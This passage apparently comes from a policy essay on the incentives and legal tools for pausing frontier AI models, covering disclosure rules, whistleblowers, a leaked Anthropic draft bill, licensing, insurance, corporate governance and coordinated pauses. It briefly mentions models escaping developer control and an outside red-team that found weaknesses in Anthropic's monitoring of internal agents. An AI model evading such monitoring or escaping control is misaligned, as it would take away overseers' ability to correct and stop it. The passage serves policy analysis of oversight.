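The American fines are too small to affect a large developer's decision. Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the maximum European fine would be about $2 billion, or eleven days of revenue.

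Under both state laws, developers must review the risks before they use a model "extensively" in-house, but neither law defines the word. Developers send the states summaries instead of test results, and the states have no independent way to check the summaries. Companies also decide for themselves which changes to a model are large enough to report. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools every day in February. By March it may be able to do far more, although no single change seemed large enough to report.

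In Europe, a developer must provide the detailed report only when it places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper think that building a model into a working internal system often counts as placing it on the market, but nobody has yet tested that reading.

Rules that apply mainly to released models can push developers towards keeping models in-house. In the earlier example of a developer with a narrow lead, leasing the new model would add about $18 billion a year. If leakage to rivals cost $15 billion, the developer would gain $3 billion by leasing. A law that required $4 billion of extra safeguards only for released models would turn that gain into a loss of $1 billion. To remedy this, Kwon and Casper suggest applying the same requirements to comparable models wherever the company uses them.

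*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. It gives priority to four questions: which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it would respond to them, how the internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones, what safeguards are in place, and what share of the changes to its training process a human expert reviews.

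Developers can reasonably object that some of the facts in such reports are trade secrets. If a company reveals that it has moved half its chips to internal research, its rivals learn about its strategy and may speed up their own research. But a rival can't build a better model by learning how many training changes a person reviews. For the sensitive facts, Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing rough figures, publishing after a delay, or showing the details only to regulators and auditors who must keep them confidential. Regulators of banks, nuclear plants and drug companies already handle secrets on similar terms.

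Confidentiality does less to protect a company from the consequences of embarrassing findings, because a regulator who learns in private that its safeguards are weak may still act. The company therefore has a reason not to examine its own practices too closely. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this risk. A law could reduce it by specifying which tests developers must run, instead of only requiring them to report what they find.

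Someone also has to check the companies' answers. A researcher from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI later gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment. Outside testing like this is much better evidence than a summary a company writes about itself, but American law doesn't require the companies to allow it again.

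### Protection for staff who report problems

For models that never leave the company, employees may be the only reliable source of information about broken rules. SB 53 makes large developers provide an anonymous channel for concerns and give monthly updates on their investigations. It protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A sales manager or product engineer who comes across evidence of such a risk by chance may not be covered. The RAISE Act has no equivalent provision.

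Even a well-protected employee can lose money by reporting a problem, because halting a system may lower the value of their shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report securities fraud between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties it collects in large cases. Under the same formula, SB 53's maximum fine would produce a reward of at most $300,000, so rewards of this kind would need to be based on much larger fines.

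### Power to stop a model

The American government has already used its export-control powers to stop a frontier model. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company shut off access for everyone, presumably because it couldn't check each user's nationality. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day.

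A government can take a leased model off the market within hours, over its owner's objections. Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) called the order the most significant American step so far to restrict advanced models. Anthropic could still sell older models, which limited the loss. But export controls govern who may have access to a technology. They set no safety standard for developers to meet in advance, and they are poorly suited to a danger that arises inside an American company's own data centres.

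Congress has been considering more suitable powers, including the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes independent audits, incident reports and duties that grow with the size of the developer. After the Hugging Face hack, one Democratic congressman wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

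Anthropic has its own proposal for when the government could block an AI model. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June that Dario Amodei, the company's CEO, wanted mandatory testing for the most serious risks. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it showed a foreseeable, imminent risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control.

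Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model. Hashim (2026) notes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft wouldn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

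The word "imminent" could matter more than the thresholds. In the earlier illustration, a model had a 1 per cent chance of doing $20 trillion of harm. Its expected harm of $200 billion is 200 times the draft's damage threshold, but a judge might well decide that a 1 per cent risk isn't imminent. The draft might then not cover rare, enormous disasters, which owners have the weakest incentives to prevent.

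Delaying a shutdown for a court hearing also has a cost. If the $200 billion of expected harm is spread evenly over 90 days, letting the model run during two weeks of argument costs society about $31 billion. Wrongly stopping a safe model for two weeks costs Anthropic about $2.6 billion in revenue. On these numbers, stopping the model before the hearing is better if more than about one order in twelve turns out to be justified. That threshold would be higher if customers lost much more than they pay for the model.

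Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. The company has some reason to worry. Nolan reports that in August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon and found that the government had retaliated against it, although an appeals panel upheld a related measure in September. Cimino compared the proposed procedure to the one for urgent workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, whereas some mistakes with AI would be permanent. He noted that even the workplace law lets a judge issue a temporary order without first notifying the company. A stop that expires after a few days unless a court renews it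 would partly address both concerns.

The draft also relies on evaluators who certify themselves. Developers may pay them, provided the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results". But a developer can still hire a more agreeable evaluator the following year, and the lawyer Charlie Bullock expects evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. When the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a common fund, the auditors became about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less. Governments could pay AI evaluators the same way, though few people are qualified to do the work, and many of them might want to work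 for a frontier developer.

Finally, the draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. That would remove the safeguard of having several regulators, which helped to ground the Boeing 737 MAX. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it would rewrite this part after the criticism. Cimino said the company wanted to leave states a role in regulating a developer's ability to shut a model down. Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on security, containment failures and automated research, but thinks that as a whole it reads like business interests winning out over safety.

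### Permission before use

The government bears the burden of proof when it seeks a court order, but under licensing the owner does. In their Apollo Research report, Stix and colleagues looked for precedents in industries where American law regulates dangerous products before they go on sale.

| Material | Permission needed | Typical exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous pathogens and toxins | A laboratory must register before it holds them, and the FBI checks its staff | Small amounts of some toxins |
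| New chemicals | The maker must notify the regulator at least 90 days before production and wait for its finding | Small quantities for research |
| New pesticides | A permit for large field trials, then registration before sale | Trials on up to 10 acres of land |

Licensing makes it cheaper for an owner to stop a model, because a model that isn't yet on sale has no income to interrupt and no customers to lose. It also gives the owner a reason to pay for better tests. Merck could keep selling Vioxx while the evidence was unclear, but an owner waiting for a licence loses money every day the evidence stays unclear. If a new model would bring in an extra $59 million a day, as in the earlier estimate for Anthropic, a test that brought approval forward by a month would be worth about $1.8 billion.

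The exemptions are harder to apply to AI. A new pesticide used on ten acres can do only limited damage, and a regulator can measure the field. A single copy of a model on a research computer may be as dangerous as a thousand copies if it can reach the internet. Kwon and Casper suggest measuring the total computing power a company has used to run a model. This is harder to disguise than a description of the model's purpose, but it may not track the danger very closely.

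A bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would forbid companies to deploy an advanced AI system without taking part in government evaluations, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. A developer could therefore use a powerful model in its own research for years without breaking the ban.

Licensing also has drawbacks. A regulator may be too cautious because it gets much more blame for allowing a disaster than for delaying a useful product. Established companies can also handle a long application more easily than a startup can, and a licence could protect their profits from new competitors.

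### Liability and insurance

Liability raises the owner's loss, but only up to what the owner can pay. In the 90-day illustration, a company worth $1.5 trillion carried on because its expected loss from doing so was $15 billion, while halting would have cost $16.6 billion.

Compulsory insurance could make up the difference, because the owner would pay premiums for the risk while the model was running, even if no accident happened. If an insurer charged exactly what it expected to pay out, $160 billion of cover against the 1 per cent risk would cost $1.6 billion for the 90 days. Any more cover would make the halt the cheaper choice. But the policy would have to cover $18.5 trillion to make the owner bear the whole $20 trillion of harm.

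The reinsurers that cover the world's largest catastrophes had less than $1 trillion of combined capital in 2025, so Anthropic's warning to investors about the industry's capacity is right for the worst disasters. The smaller sum may be insurable, but covering it would be a very large bet on a single company. Insurers prefer many separate risks, such as house fires in different cities, because few happen at once. But a fault in one model could bring claims from thousands of its users on the same day. Insurers also have almost no past accidents to base a price on.

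Even limited insurance would give someone outside the company a financial reason to inspect the model. American nuclear operators also share the cost of large accidents. They buy about $500 million of insurance for each site, and if an accident costs more, they all contribute to a joint fund of roughly $16 billion. Each operator can therefore lose money because of a competitor's carelessness. The law that sets up this arrangement also protects the industry by limiting what operators owe in total.

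The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that when an AI system causes a small accident, courts should also make the company pay for the risk of a much larger one. Suppose a model does $100 million of damage through a fault that had a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing $20 trillion of damage. A court would add $20 billion in punitive damages, which a company worth $1.5 trillion can pay. The company would then pay for the extreme risk before a catastrophe could bankrupt it or kill everyone. The 1-in-1,000 chance would be difficult to estimate, however. American courts also rarely allow punitive damages of more than nine times the actual damage, and this award would be 200 times, so the idea would probably need new legislation.

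Liability can discourage disclosure, because a company's own safety tests become evidence against it. A law could reduce that problem by treating developers that test and report promptly more leniently than those that avoid learning about risks. Cimino says Anthropic's draft would leave the states' ordinary liability law in place.

### Who controls Anthropic and OpenAI

Ownership rules can change how much weight a company's directors give to other people's losses. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profit against the interests of people the company affects and against its stated purpose, which is to develop AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

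In the 90-day illustration, outsiders bore $185 billion of the expected harm. Directors would choose the halt if they gave outsiders' losses just 1 per cent of the weight they gave the company's own. If the halt also permanently lowered the company's value by 5 per cent, that weight would have to be about 41 per cent. A modest concern for the public is therefore enough to change a close decision, but not a decision where halting threatens the company's position.

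Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, gives directors wide discretion in balancing profit against public benefit. Shareholders who together own as little as $2 million of shares in a listed public benefit corporation can sue over that balance, but the directors will usually win if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and made a decision that a sensible person could have made. People who own no shares cannot bring such a case, even if a model harms them. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) quotes Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, who thinks the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

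The Long-Term Benefit Trust is Anthropic's stronger safeguard. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and they generally elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's prospectus. The seven co-founders hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Employees hold a class of shares with votes on a few specific questions. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also regards the Trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

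Sharma found that outside shareholders can sue to enforce the Trust's terms only if they have held at least 10 per cent of the relevant votes for a year, and they must keep at least that much until the case ends. Very few investors could do this. Someone who had bought every share in Anthropic's record offering would have owned about 5 per cent of the company, though a larger percentage of the relevant votes, because some partners' shares carry none. The trustees, the company and the founders do not have to meet this condition to enforce the terms.

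OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. Under terms that the attorneys general of Delaware and California accepted in October 2025, the foundation appoints and removes the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt a release. On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits. As written, this duty is stricter than Anthropic's.

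However, the foundation has more money at stake than Anthropic's trustees do. It received about 26 per cent of OpenAI, which would be worth about $220 billion at the March 2026 valuation, although later share sales have probably reduced the percentage. If a halt lowered OpenAI's value by 5 per cent, the foundation would have about $11 billion less for its charitable work. When the arrangement began, nearly the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the company, so the foundation was largely supervising itself.

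| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who can order a pause | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board | The chief executive; the board; the foundation's safety committee, for releases |
| Who can overrule them | The board; the Trust, by replacing directors; the founders and employees together | The foundation, by replacing directors |
| Who can enforce the structure from outside | Shareholders with 10% of the relevant votes | The two attorneys general |

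In both companies, the chief executive can usually start a pause and is also the person investors will blame for the lost revenue. At Anthropic, Amodei is also a founder, so he shares in the 50.1 per cent vote. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which reduces what they would lose from a halt, though the causes they support would lose it instead. OpenAI's 2023 crisis showed that the legal right to make a decision is of little use if most of the staff refuse to accept it.

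### Paying for a 90-day delay

Sharma proposes that a board find out what a 90-day delay would cost before it approves a launch. He presents 90 days as a stress test and doesn't claim that every delay should last that long. The proposal is part of a broader test of whether a company has the authority to pause, the money to sustain the pause, and consequences for anyone who bypasses it. He also says that whoever overrides a pause should record their name and reasons before the release.

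Anthropic's lost revenue over 90 days came to about $16.6 billion at the third-quarter rate, or 11 per cent of its available cash and credit, which a board could set aside. If revenue grew by another 47 per cent, the reserve would have to rise to about $24 billion, so the company would need to update it every quarter.

A reserve prevents a missed payment or a default during a halt, so executives can't argue that the company lacks the money to stop. The company still loses the money it spends, but chip contracts could lower the costs by letting a developer suspend payments during a safety pause, though suppliers would charge for that right. The board could also lower the costs of a halt by leaving paused weeks out of the sales targets that determine bonuses.

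The proposal's weakness is that the company runs the test on itself, and a board can spend the reserve on something else. Anthropic and OpenAI have already rewritten promises to pause. A lender or regulator could make the reserve harder to divert by requiring the company to hold it, much as bank regulators require capital that shareholders can't withdraw in good years.

### When a rule binds only one firm

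A rule that stops only one developer can greatly increase its competitor's profits. In the earlier example, two equally good developers each earned $26 billion a year because competition held the price at $8 an hour. If the law stops one of them, that developer loses its $26 billion a year. The other can then charge $50 an hour and earn $394 billion a year, a gain of $368 billion. Customers pay for most of that gain, and much of the danger remains because the other developer is still operating.

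The same arithmetic explains why no developer wants to stop first. Suppose each model in use adds $20 billion to both developers' expected losses from a disaster. The table shows one developer's yearly result, depending on what both do.

| | Rival pauses | Rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | $0 | −$20 billion |
| Developer carries on | +$374 billion | −$14 billion |

The developer does better by carrying on, whatever its rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both carry on and each loses $14 billion, though both would have been better off pausing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the industry in these terms after the employees' July appeal, "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei and Pachocki signed it. The appeal asked Washington to support an international effort to develop tools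 for slowing automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

Some rules avoid this problem. Reporting incidents costs little, so a company that obeys a duty to report loses few customers to one that doesn't. Governments with large markets can also bind companies based elsewhere. A developer that wants to sell in Europe has to follow European rules wherever it trains its models, though it may decide not to sell there if complying is too much trouble.

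### What an agreement would need

A joint pause can last only if cheating costs a developer more than it earns. In the example, a developer that secretly carried on for a year would gain $374 billion, more than any fine it is likely to face. If the others found out after a month, it would have gained about $31 billion, so smaller penalties can deter cheating if it is detected sooner.

Anthropic set out similar conditions in June. Daily Caller News Foundation quotes the company as saying it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner". Anthropic's conditions were that several well-funded developers in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms, and that nobody should be able to use the pause to move ahead in secret. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI argued democratic governments must ultimately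 set the rules, rather than private companies acting alone.

Companies probably could not make such an agreement on their own, because American competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back products. The rule is sensible, since rivals can use the shortage to raise prices. A pause could be profitable for AI developers too, as the earlier example of less frequent model releases showed. A government would have to authorise the agreement and check that its limits matched the danger and ended when the danger did.

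Inspectors could verify limits on training more easily than limits on how developers use their models internally. The largest training runs need data centres that use as much electricity as a city, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips. It is much harder to tell from outside whether a data centre is answering customers' questions or running AI research. An agreement that limited training but ignored internal use would let developers use their existing models to prepare the next ones.

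The Trump administration objects to a pause because "the Chinese won't pause", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported. If that is right, an American pause would give up the lead and remove only part of the danger. But China's government might predict the same about America, and if each country believes the other won't stop, that is enough to keep both going. An agreement to pause also couldn't control models whose weights are already public.

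The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that limited CFCs, restricted trade with countries that didn't join. Its members agreed to stop buying the gases from non-members, and later to stop selling to them, so those countries lost customers and supplies. Members of an AI agreement could refuse to sell chips to non-members or to buy AI services from them. This would put the most pressure on countries that depend on imported chips, and much less on a country that can make its own.
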